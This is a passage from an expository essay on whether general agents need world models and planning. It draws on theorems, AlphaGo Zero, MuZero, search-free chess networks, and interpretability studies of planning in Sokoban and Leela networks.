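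The assumption that the agent does well at every goal is harder to defend. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any δ below 1, an imperfect deterministic agent whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal will exceed that limit on some sufficiently deep goal. This could happen, for example, because small shortfalls multiply. An agent that does 99 per cent as well as possible on each of 100 independent sub-goals does only 37 per cent as well as possible on the whole sequence. The guaranteed error can therefore shrink to zero only for a perfect agent, and for other agents it stops shrinking at the depth where they no longer perform well enough.

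Lu and colleagues conclude that real agents have accurate models only of parts of their world. They test individual transitions to find those on which the agent's bets are reliable. In a maze of 625 cells, they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed this test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent consistently fetched the key and unlocked the door, but when they sent it to write on the paper, it often got stuck in loops.

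This agent also planned with an explicit model, so it was bound to have trouble where the model was inaccurate. The researchers' test compares the agent's bets with the true probability, so the transitions that pass have low errors partly because of how they were selected. Still, Lu and colleagues are surely right that an agent needs accurate predictions only where its goals depend on them, just as someone can run a hospital very well without knowing how its lifts work.

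### Agents that are good on average

A less demanding assumption is that the agent does well on average across many goals, with some complete failures. Nayebi proved that this is enough to limit the average error of the model, even if the agent chooses partly at random. With one choice of constants, the average error is at most about

1.73/√N + 1.5d

where N is the number of tries in each bet and d is the average failure rate. There is also a small term that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. If d is 0.04, the limit is about 0.23 for 100 tries and 0.08 for 10,000. Longer bets reduce only the first part, so an agent that fails at some fixed rate isn't forced to have a perfect model however long the bets are.

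This makes the theorem much more relevant to real agents, and it helps to explain why the experiment with 20 states worked. But we can't tell from an average how accurately any particular transition is predicted. The world in that experiment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so an average error of 0.01 could mean that every prediction is slightly wrong, or that 20 are completely wrong and the rest are perfect. The errors may be harmless, but they may also affect a step that everything else depends on. Lu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to log in to a website before it can do anything there.

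Nayebi's theorem also averages over bets that test every transition equally. If the agent's actual tasks never depend on some part of the world, it can perform well on them without modeling that part. In these theorems, "general" always means general across a specified set of goals, and a smaller set requires a less complete model.

The theorems also don't cover some kinds of knowledge. They concern new goals in the same world, while the premise about general intelligence also includes new situations. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier theorem, by two of them, that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. They argue that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Nayebi adds that even a perfect record of what each action leads to isn't enough to determine what would have happened on a particular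 occasion if the agent had acted differently. From such a record, the robot could learn that pulling the door works half the time, but not whether a pull would have worked on the occasion when a push failed.

### A model in the policy may not be a planner

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the agent's policy contains a world model, but doesn't prove that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem therefore strongly supports the second premise, that acting well towards new goals requires knowing what actions lead to. It leaves open the third premise, that an agent must use this knowledge to play out sequences of actions when it chooses.

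A printed tide table contains much of the same information as Kelvin's tide predictor, and a reader could work out the rhythms of the tide from it. But nothing in the table combines those rhythms to make a prediction. Similarly, a robot could store an answer to every bet about the door. An observer could calculate the probability from those answers, even if nothing inside the robot represented it.

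An agent couldn't store every answer separately, because there are too many goals. For a world with 20 states and 5 actions, Cifuentes's formula gives around 10⁶⁰ goals with two alternatives at depth 1, and the number grows exponentially with depth. An agent of realistic size has to work out most of its answers from something more compact, and knowledge of what actions lead to is an obvious candidate. This makes it more likely that a general agent really uses its model, but it could use the model only during training, as in amortised planning.

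Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. This is true if it means that a general agent must end up with knowledge of its world. It would be misleading as a claim about training methods, because the theorem doesn't restrict how the agent acquires that knowledge. If a model-free method produces a competent enough agent, the theorem implies that the agent has learned a model. Researchers have found signs of planning inside some networks trained with model-free methods.

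The method can also miss knowledge that an agent has. An agent with an excellent model and a poor planner will bet badly, and an observer will extract a poor model from its choices. Lu and colleagues make no claim about transitions that fail their test, because either the agent's model or its planning could be at fault. This limits the use of extracted models to check whether an agent is safe, which is one of the uses Richens and colleagues suggest.

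The betting method cannot show whether an agent plans, however much it is improved, because it uses only the agent's choices. If one agent simulates every option and another makes the same choices using a trained network without any search, the method will extract the same model from both. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at how the agents reach their choices, or compare how well they do with different amounts of time to search.

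## Recognition and search in board games

Board game programs are a good test of whether an agent needs to search when it acts, because researchers can switch off the search without changing the trained network. The drop in playing strength shows how much the search contributed.

According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), Alan Turing proposed the classic design for a chess program in 1952, in which a search function looks ahead and an evaluation function scores the positions it reaches. Deep Blue still worked this way when it beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Programs took much longer to reach this level in Go. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, by four games to one, at least ten years earlier than experts had expected.

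AlphaGo first learned to imitate human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself.

### How AlphaGo Zero chooses a move

Go has 361 possible first moves, so there are about 130,000 ways to play the first two. In its first training run, AlphaGo Zero ran only 1,600 simulations per move, in about 0.4 seconds, so it needed a good way to choose which lines of play to simulate.

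It uses a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, which is a policy, and an estimate of who will win, which is a value function. The value runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Each simulation has three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest score until it reaches a position it hasn't evaluated yet.
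2. The network evaluates that position and gives a probability for each possible move from there.
3. For every move along the way, the program adds one to its count of visits and updates the average value of the positions it has led to.

The score in step 1 is

Q + cP√T / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average value so far, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. P is the probability the network gave the move, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, and T is the total number of simulations for all moves in that position. The constant c controls how much the program explores. Suppose c is 1 and the program has run 100 simulations:

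| Move | P | N | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

The next simulation tries C. The network gave C a low probability, but the few positions the program has examined after it look good. If later positions look worse, C's average falls and the program goes back to A. A move with both a low P and a low Q gets very few simulations, which is how the network keeps the amount of computation manageable.

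After the last simulation, the program picks its move according to the visit counts, so it is most likely to play the move it examined most. The counts also become training data. If C ends up with 55 per cent of the visits, training moves the network's probability for C in that position from 0.1 towards 0.55. It also moves the value towards the actual result of the game. The network learns by reducing

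(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the result, v is the predicted value, π is each move's share of the visits and p is the network's probability for that move. (The full formula also has a small penalty for large weights.) The improved network then guides the next search, which produces better targets, and so on.

This is amortised planning in a loop, and it avoids a weakness of the law of effect. A program that only strengthens the moves of games it won also strengthens the bad moves in those games. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an interview with a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, stresses that the tree search instead suggests a better choice at every move.

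After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A similar network that Silver and colleagues trained on human games was better at predicting human experts' moves but was a much weaker player. AlphaGo Zero was surprisingly late to learn the ladder, a long forced sequence of captures that human beginners learn early. This may be because a ladder's outcome can depend on a stone at the other end of the board, even though each move is easy to follow.

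### Planning without the rules

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied almost the same method to chess and shogi. Both programs can compute the exact position that follows each move because their programmers supplied the rules.

MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues published in 2020, learns its own world model. It converts the current position into a list of numbers. The world model takes this list and a move, and outputs a new list and any immediate reward. Another part of the network outputs move probabilities and a value for any such list. MuZero then searches through these lists much as AlphaGo Zero searches through positions. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and also learned 57 Atari games without being given their rules.

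Training only makes the lists useful for predicting rewards, values and moves, so they don't have to describe the board and can leave out anything that doesn't help the program win. This makes learning easier, but the model might lack the information a player needs for a new goal, such as losing on purpose.

The methods behind these programs have since become much cheaper. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, the open-source program KataGo cut the computing needed to train a strong Go player by a factor of 40 in 2020. With help from AI coding tools, one person can now do for a few thousand dollars what once took a research team.

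### What search adds to the same network

Researchers measure playing strength in Elo points. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75 per cent against them. Ratings from different groups of players aren't directly comparable.

After 40 days of training, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. Without search, playing the move its network rated most probable, it reached 3,055. If the Elo formula holds over such a large gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. But the network alone was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which was rated 3,144 with search.

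*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) made the same comparison in chess, using AlphaZero and its open-source counterpart, Leela Chess Zero.

| Program | Plays the most probable move | Rates the position after each move | Runs 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The method in the middle column already involves a little planning, because the program uses the rules to generate every possible next position, then compares these positions. This adds 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela. The full search adds a further 478 points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela.

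Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, measured both halves of the combination. They trained a network of 2.7 billion parameters, built like a language model, on text records of board games. It predicts the next position, lists the legal moves and estimates their values, so a search can use it instead of a separate program that knows the rules. These are its estimated ratings in chess:

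| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| 100 simulations without a trained network | 805 |
| Network alone | 2,923 |
| Network with 100 simulations | 2,988 |
| Network with 2,000 simulations | 3,209 |

With the same number of simulations, a player without learned guidance rates more than 2,000 points lower than one with it. The unguided player treats all moves as equally promising and judges positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. The gap is strong evidence that learned recognition must guide search. Recognition also contributes far more than search here, since the first 100 simulations add only 65 points to the network's rating.

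Better recognition also strengthens programs that search. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) gave Leela a new network of about the same size as its old one. Without search, the new network was 278 points stronger at picking moves. With search, the improvement was smaller but still over 100 points, and Leela then beat Stockfish, the usual champion, in several computer tournaments.

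Stockfish relies more on search than Leela does. It examines far more positions and evaluates them with a small, fast network. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that Stockfish was still ahead on one rating list in April 2026, with 3,652 to Leela's 3,444. So more search can make up for weaker recognition, though Stockfish still uses some recognition to guide its search.

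Some mistakes are very hard to correct by searching more. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Leela was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side can't break. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated the game as an easy win for itself, and its evaluation didn't drop much for over 100 moves. One of the paper's networks put the chance of a draw at 76 per cent without any search. In a fortress, nothing changes for a very long time, so looking further ahead reveals little unless the program can recognise what kind of position it is.

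### Grandmaster chess without search

The best-known counterexample to premise 3, that an agent must play out sequences of actions when it chooses, is a chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained. It is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 270 million parameters. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The network learned to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after each move. To play, it rates all the legal moves and picks the one with the highest rating.

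The network reached a rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess at blitz, a fast form of chess. Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster level. The network also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with search. It can't have done this by memorising positions, because only 1.3 per cent of the puzzles started from a position in its training data.

The network's rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2,299. Ratings against people and against programs may not be comparable, and people often resign lost games that a program would keep playing. Chess masters who studied the games also found that the network sometimes made tactical blunders, which programs exploited more reliably than people did. Blitz gives people little time to search, so the network earned its higher rating mostly against opponents who were also relying heavily on recognition.

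*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for such networks. It points out that online ratings run well above in-person ratings, and that nobody has tested these networks in slow games. That seems right, but a network that plays well below grandmaster level would still be a serious counterexample.

The network had two other weaknesses that came from looking at one position at a time. It had no record of earlier positions, so it couldn't tell when a move would cause a draw by repetition, and Ruoss and colleagues had to add a separate check for this. It could also play aimlessly when it was winning easily. Its training labels gave every forced checkmate a 100 per cent chance of winning, whether it took three moves or ten, so the network might switch from one winning plan to another without finishing any of them. To prevent this, the researchers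 let Stockfish choose among the network's top moves once they all looked certain to win. The player on Lichess therefore used a little search, but only after the network had built a winning position. Schultz and colleagues later made this help unnecessary by also training their network to predict the move a chess engine would choose.

Newer networks that play without search have improved on the 2024 network. Monroe and Chalmers matched it with about a thirtieth of the computation per move, mainly by representing the relations between squares in a way that suits chess. The 2026 network, which has 191 million parameters, is rated 2,374 when it picks a move directly and 2,466 when it evaluates the position after each possible move. The 2024 network is rated 2,299 on the same scale.

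But accuracy still falls as the solution gets longer. Miłosz and colleagues tested the 2026 network on positions with a forced checkmate, where it had to play a correct move at every step. After the right first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four, so dividing the success rate on mates in five by the rate on mates in four gives a rough estimate of how often the network finds the first move of a mate in five.

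| Moves to checkmate | Solved | Estimated first-move accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

The network therefore goes wrong more often on long mates partly because the first move is harder to find, not only because there are more chances to make a mistake. We'd expect this if a network can compress shallow searches more easily than deep ones. Still, the network finds the first move of a mate in five three times out of four without any explicit search, which is impressive.

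Puzzles aren't a complete measure of playing strength, though. Miłosz and colleagues also trained a version of the network directly on puzzles. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent, but its rating dropped by 258 points.

### Whether the search has only moved to training

Defenders of premise 3 can reply that every label came from a Stockfish search. Creating the labels took roughly as much search as playing both sides of ten million games at 1.5 seconds a move. On this view, Ruoss and colleagues moved the planning into training rather than removing it. They call this amortised planning in their paper's title.

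Without the search, the network would have had nothing to learn from, which is a good reply to anyone who uses the network to argue that intelligence needs no planning at all. Ruoss and colleagues also think this kind of training is unlikely to produce a player much better than its teacher. Monroe and colleagues found that the kind of network their teacher used hardly mattered, and concluded that the teacher's strength, including its search, was far more important.

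However, the reply doesn't defend premise 3, which is that an agent must play out sequences when it chooses. The network does no explicit search then, although researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside other chess networks. Where its skill came from doesn't affect this, just as a person who has memorised the multiplication table doesn't need to add up sevens, even though someone once did. The defender could instead claim that planning must happen either in training or in use, but that is a weaker premise.

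Not every difficult game requires search, even during training. In 2022 DeepMind's program DeepNash learned Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces, through model-free self-play. It used no search in training or in play, and it reached the top three on a website where it played against human experts.

In chess, self-play without search has so far achieved much less. Miłosz and colleagues continued training the 2026 network this way for about 2,000 steps, and the best version gained only 17 ± 8 points. It solved some new puzzles, mostly ones where the network had already ranked the right move second or third, but made no progress on those where the right move had a probability below about 5 per cent. A learner that only gets feedback on the moves it plays will rarely discover a good move that it almost never tries. AlphaGo Zero's search can find such moves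 because its formula makes it return to moves it has neglected. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because this was a short run with a network that was already very strong.

### How much training can replace search

In 2021 Andy Jones measured the trade-off by training many AlphaZero-style players on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. Ten times as much computing in training could replace about fifteen times as much during play, down to a minimum of one simulation per move. For example, a player that needed 1,500 units of computing to choose each move could play equally well with 100 after ten times as much training. Because training happens once and search is repeated at every move, a program that plays enough games should do more of its planning in advance. Jones used boards no larger than 9 by 9 and tested every player on the same game it was trained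 on.

In a 2021 paper, Hamrick and colleagues also studied where planning helps MuZero, using Atari games, control tasks and Go on a small board. They found that planning helped most during learning, because it gave the policy better targets and led the agent to more useful experience. Shallow, simple searches did as well as more complex ones except in the hardest reasoning tasks. Planning alone was not enough for the agent to generalise well to new situations. These findings support critics of premise 3, who think most of the benefit of planning can be stored, but they also support the weaker premise that planning has to happen somewhere.

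Schultz and colleagues tested another way to combine recognition and search. In their external search, a separate program runs the tree search using the network's predictions. In their internal search, the network writes out the whole search as text before it gives a move. They trained the network on written search trees with two to five options at each step and up to three further moves of look-ahead. The trees it wrote had the requested shape 99.6 per cent of the time, and it played better when prompted for a larger tree. In one example, the network first preferred a losing move, then found the only winning one after searching a step further.

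This makes recognition harder to distinguish from search. Each piece of text comes from a network that learned to continue examples, but together the pieces simulate possible moves and compare the results. By the definitions used here, that is planning by simulation at the time of choice, even though no separate search program is running.

### New positions, new rules

Training in advance helps only if it covers the situations the player will face. Ruoss and colleagues also tested a smaller version of their network, with 9 million parameters, on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. The network's rating against programs fell from 2,054 in standard chess to 1,539 in Chess960.

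Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network with 270 million parameters to copy Stockfish's best move, then tested it in unfamiliar situations. It nearly always made legal moves, and even on boards with up to 15 white knights, 90 per cent of its moves were legal. But it chose Stockfish's preferred move on only 2 per cent of those boards, so it had learned the rules for moving pieces much better than how to choose good moves in a new setting.

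In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six at ordinary chess and fifth at Chess960. On Lichess, where it played people and programs, it did equally well at the two games. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people also rely on familiar patterns and openings, whereas Stockfish searches the same way wherever the pieces start.

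They also tried Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. The network came last, though it won 76 of its 250 games as Black. Horde is close to the test that Lake and colleagues imagined, where the pieces move as before but the goal is different. The contest was unfair because the network's opponents had the rules of Horde built in, while nobody could tell the network the new goal. That unfairness reflects an important difference between the two kinds of program. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde either, but a programmer can give a search program a new winning condition, whereas a network like this one has no input for it and needs more training.

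More training may be enough to handle a variant that someone has thought of in advance. Schultz and colleagues included Chess960 in their training data, and 2,000 simulations then added about as much strength in Chess960 as in ordinary chess (324 points compared with 340 on their internal scale). This suggests that search is especially valuable when training has left a gap, rather than whenever a game has many possible starting positions.

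### What board games can establish

In chess, search typically adds a few hundred rating points to a network of fixed size. In Go, it added over 2,000 to AlphaGo Zero. Premise 3 is therefore false if it means that a program must search to play these games well. It is true in practice of the strongest engines, which all search. Premise 4, that recognition must guide search, has much better support, because a program that searches without recognition plays like a beginner.

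But board games have exact rules that never change, which gives search an advantage it often lacks elsewhere. A chess program can look 20 moves ahead without error about where the pieces will be. A learned model loses some of this accuracy even in chess. On randomly generated boards, Schultz and colleagues' network predicted the next position correctly 99.6 per cent of the time. If it kept that rate for 20 moves, about 8 per cent of its simulated games would contain a mistake. Errors would be far more common in a kitchen or a business negotiation.

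The fixed rules help recognition too. Because winning always means the same thing, a network can learn one value function from billions of examples and never has to change it. Stored values work best on this kind of task, so board games provide little evidence about premise 2, that general intelligence means acting well towards new goals in new situations. A better test would be to give a program a different goal in each game, such as losing as slowly as possible or keeping both knights to the end, and measure how much search helps when the program hasn't practised for that goal.

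## Planning in networks that were not designed to plan

Switching off a chess program's search shows what the search adds, but the remaining network may still look ahead. Its designers did not choose what most of its calculations do. If some of them work out what would follow from a move, the network can plan without a search program, and it is a weaker counterexample to premise 3 than it seems.

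### Behaviour, representation and cause

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The definition allows any method of prediction and doesn't require a separate world model or search procedure.

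One behavioural test for planning is to give a network extra time before its first move, which should help an agent that plans but not one that only looks up responses. But extra time could also help for reasons other than planning. For example, a network may need several rounds of calculation to pass information from one side of a board to the other.

Another test is to look for a representation of the plan inside the network. When a network receives an input, its units produce numbers called activations. Researchers train a *probe*, a very simple classifier, to predict the agent's future moves from these numbers. They check that it does much better than a probe trained on the raw input alone or on an untrained network's activations. Otherwise, the probe might be computing the moves itself.

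A successful probe still doesn't prove that the agent plans. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained model-free agents to find food and water and avoid predators in an arena of 96 by 96 squares. The agents could see only 9 by 11 squares at a time. They explored in widening loops, then took direct routes back to food they had found. The researchers used decoders, which are much like probes, to look for the agents' future positions in their activations. The results are good evidence of memory and suggestive evidence of planning, but regular habits could also make an agent's future positions predictable.

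The strongest test is to change the activations so that the probe decodes a different plan, and see whether the agent carries out that plan. If it does, the representation helps cause the behaviour.

### Sokoban and time to think

Most of this research uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, and would have to stand inside a wall to push a box away from it. So a box against a wall can only slide along it, and a box in a corner can't move at all. Pushing a box against a wall that has no free target beside it makes the puzzle unsolvable. Trial and error is therefore a poor method within a single attempt.

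Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on 900,000 Sokoban levels, each with four boxes. It learned only from rewards for finishing a level or getting a box onto a target, and from small penalties for taking a box off a target and for each step. The network has three layers with memory, and it runs through them three times before every move. Nothing in it was built to simulate moves or compare plans.

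After a billion steps of training, the reward-trained network solved 99 per cent of new levels. A network with a built-in procedure for simulating futures solved 84 per cent, and one modelled on dynamic programming solved 56 per cent. The reward-trained network's performance fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven boxes.

Guez and colleagues then made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. It saw the same picture each time, so it gained no new information, but its success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5 per cent. A network with a simpler kind of memory didn't improve. Guez and colleagues call their approach "behaviourist" because they judged planning by its effects, without assuming a particular mechanism. They ask whether a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly should be denied that name, but the argument about general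 intelligence is about the mechanism itself.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network and learned more about why extra time helps it. On levels that the agent could solve only with extra time, it pushed its first box about four steps too early when it did not get that time. Standing still for six steps raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent, though standing still for more than about sixteen helped slightly less. The agent sometimes gained time by walking in a circle before doing anything irreversible, and the plan that probes could read from its activations changed 60 per cent faster during these circles than at other times.

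### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues trained another copy of the network and looked in its activations for two facts about each square of the grid: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They used tiny probes, each of which took the 32 activations for one square in one layer and output up, down, left, right or never. These probes did far better than probes that were given the board itself.

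Together, the answers for all the squares look like a route map, with arrows running from boxes to targets. The map develops in the first few steps of a level. Several routes grow at once, some forward from a box and others backward from a target. In one example, the map first showed an obvious route that was blocked, then a longer one in its place. In another, the agent changed which box was to go to which target. When the agent had five steps to think, its map matched its eventual actions more closely.

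To test whether the map affects the agent's behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They altered the activations to encode "never" along the short route and a direction towards the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases, compared with 27.8 per cent for random changes of similar size. When the choice was between two routes for a box, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent. In the earlier layers, the box interventions worked in 56 and 73 per cent of cases.

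The map also appeared at about the same point in training as the benefit from extra thinking time. This links the behavioural test to the other two and makes it much less likely that extra time helps for an unrelated reason.

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and Bush and colleagues' question, but not their results. The agents recovered 76 per cent of the findings on average. They did best on what probes can detect and missed that the network plans from both ends. This is only a partial replication, since Chung worked on both papers and the original may have been in the AI models' training data.

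The special levels were simple, so Taufeeque and colleagues tried similar interventions on hard ones. In the table, the prediction score is out of 100 and combines the share of a probe's predictions that were right with the share of real events it predicted. The last two columns show how often changing the activations changed the agent's action as intended. The first gives the average, and the second counts a success if any of the alternatives the researchers tried worked.

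| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from a square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next move from a square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicts quite well, but changing what it reads has almost no effect, so the network may contain this information without using it in that form. By contrast, the plan for the boxes predicts pushes up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90 per cent accuracy, and when the plan is altered, the agent usually follows the new version unless the new push would make the level unsolvable. This exception suggests that something in the network checks where a push leads.

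The weak effect for the agent's own moves seems to conflict with the 98.8 per cent that Bush and colleagues found. The results probably differ because the agent's route matters only while it is walking freely, as it was in their special levels. Once it is pushing a box, the plan for the box determines where it has to go.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the network's planning method from its weights. The network stores its activations in 96 *channels*, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. In a channel for "box right", a high number on a square means a box there will be pushed right. The researchers classified 59 channels as carrying the plan. Erasing the values these channels carried over from the previous step cut the number of levels solved by 57.6 per cent.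 Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen plan channels cut it by 41.3 per cent.

Suppose a box is in column 2 of an empty row and its target is in column 6. The box must be pushed right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. The network first raises the "box right" numbers in column 2, where the box is, and column 5, next to the target. A small set of weights, applied in the same way to every square, then copies a high number one square to the right, from column 2 to column 3. Another set copies a high number one square to the left, from column 5 to column 4. The two segments then meet to form a complete route. Other weights allow a route to turn a corner, but they are weaker, so routes run straight until something blocks them.

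When a route runs into a wall, the wall produces a negative number that spreads back along the route, square by square, until the route fades and an alternative can take over. The researchers checked this by forcing such numbers to be positive. In channels that hold plans for the more distant future, this stopped the next square from fading in 85 per cent of cases. In one level, the altered network planned a route through the wall.

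When two good routes start from the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other, and the slightly stronger route soon eliminates the other. Removing the connections between those channels kept both routes active.

This is recognisably planning. The weights that copy a number one square to the right encode the fact that pushing a box to the right moves it one square that way, so they are a small piece of a world model. The network uses them to extend several possible routes, then drops those that fail and picks one of the rest. Four other copies of the network, trained separately, developed the same main parts.

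But the network compares routes crudely. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it calculates a value for each complete plan, and concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search in the usual sense. The later work partly explains why. The strength of a route's activations works partly as a value, but it doesn't measure the route's length, even though the agent lost reward for every step in training. The network usually prefers shorter routes, but only because they connect first. When the researchers started it off with a route of 13 squares and another of 7, each drawn to within two squares of the target, it chose the longer one.

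The network's planning also fails on some larger boards. Its last stage accepts only boards of the original size, 10 by 10, so the researchers replaced that stage with a small probe that reads the next move. The rest of the network could then solve some much larger levels, including one of 13 by 17. But it solved a simple zigzag level only up to 15 by 15, and it solved another level at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30 or 40 by 40. On the largest board, the activations weakened as the route grew and faded out after 10 to 15 squares, because training had made the weights just strong enough for small boards. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, the network solved the zigzag at 25 by 25 and the other level at 40 by 40. The planning method therefore worked on the larger board, but the signal carrying it had been too weak. A conventional search program might run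 out of time on a large board, but it wouldn't lose the beginning of a route because the route was long.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela's chess network has 15 layers and runs through them once per move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied it without its search program. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network didn't, since it was most likely to need look-ahead in these positions. The first move in each puzzle is the network's own, the second is the opponent's reply and the third is the network's next move.

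A probe of the network's activations predicted the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same probe on an untrained copy.

For the causal test, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to a position, such as removing a pawn, that altered the best move. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced the activations for one square with those from the altered position. Replacing them on the square where the third move would land was equivalent, on average, to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50 to 13 per cent. For the most damaging of the unrelated squares, the equivalent drop was from 50 to about 37 per cent.

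They also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50 to 18 per cent. The network has about 1.5 million such numbers, so general damage is very unlikely to explain the effect.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined moves further ahead in the same network. The fifth move often had a clear effect on the choice of the first. The seventh had only a faint effect, and seems to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. Cruz also tested 609 positions where the network was split between two good first moves. Disrupting the square of one option's third move often made the network more likely to choose the other option, as we'd expect if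 it follows both lines and compares them. These effects were smaller than those for a single line.

This look-ahead is much patchier than the Sokoban network's. It is strongest when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the network then strikes on a different square, a common pattern in sacrifices. The component that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most for that pattern, especially when it ends in checkmate, and other components handle other patterns. Cruz says that the experiments can't settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The two may not be fully distinct here. The network uses information about later moves, but it seems to rely on a collection of specialised mechanisms, and nobody has found a general procedure in it that would follow any line of play.

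Even successful look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. Tests for look-ahead gave similar results on these puzzles and on solved ones, but the last layers replaced the winning move, usually a sacrifice, with a safer one. When they altered the activations to make the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

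The preference for safety is useful in most games, and the last three layers raise the network's rating from 1,117 to 2,268. But in 97 per cent of the failed puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the move it chose. Trying both moves and comparing the estimates would have corrected the choice. Leela's full engine solves these puzzles when it has enough time to search.

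### Learning to plan from reward

The Sokoban results can be read as showing that the argument for planning has failed. Guez and colleagues trained their agent with a method that is supposed to produce only habits, and it beat other agents that had planning built in. A critic can add that engineers need not care what happens inside the agent, as long as reward produces the ability.

The other reading is that reward training succeeded because it produced a planner. The argument would then be right that a capable agent needs a planner, and wrong only if it includes the claim that someone has to design one.

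The second view is persuasive because changing the plan changes what the agent does. However it was trained, this network does more than map familiar situations to learned responses. The critic has refuted a different claim, that model-free training can only produce model-free behaviour. The result is still important because many people believed that claim.

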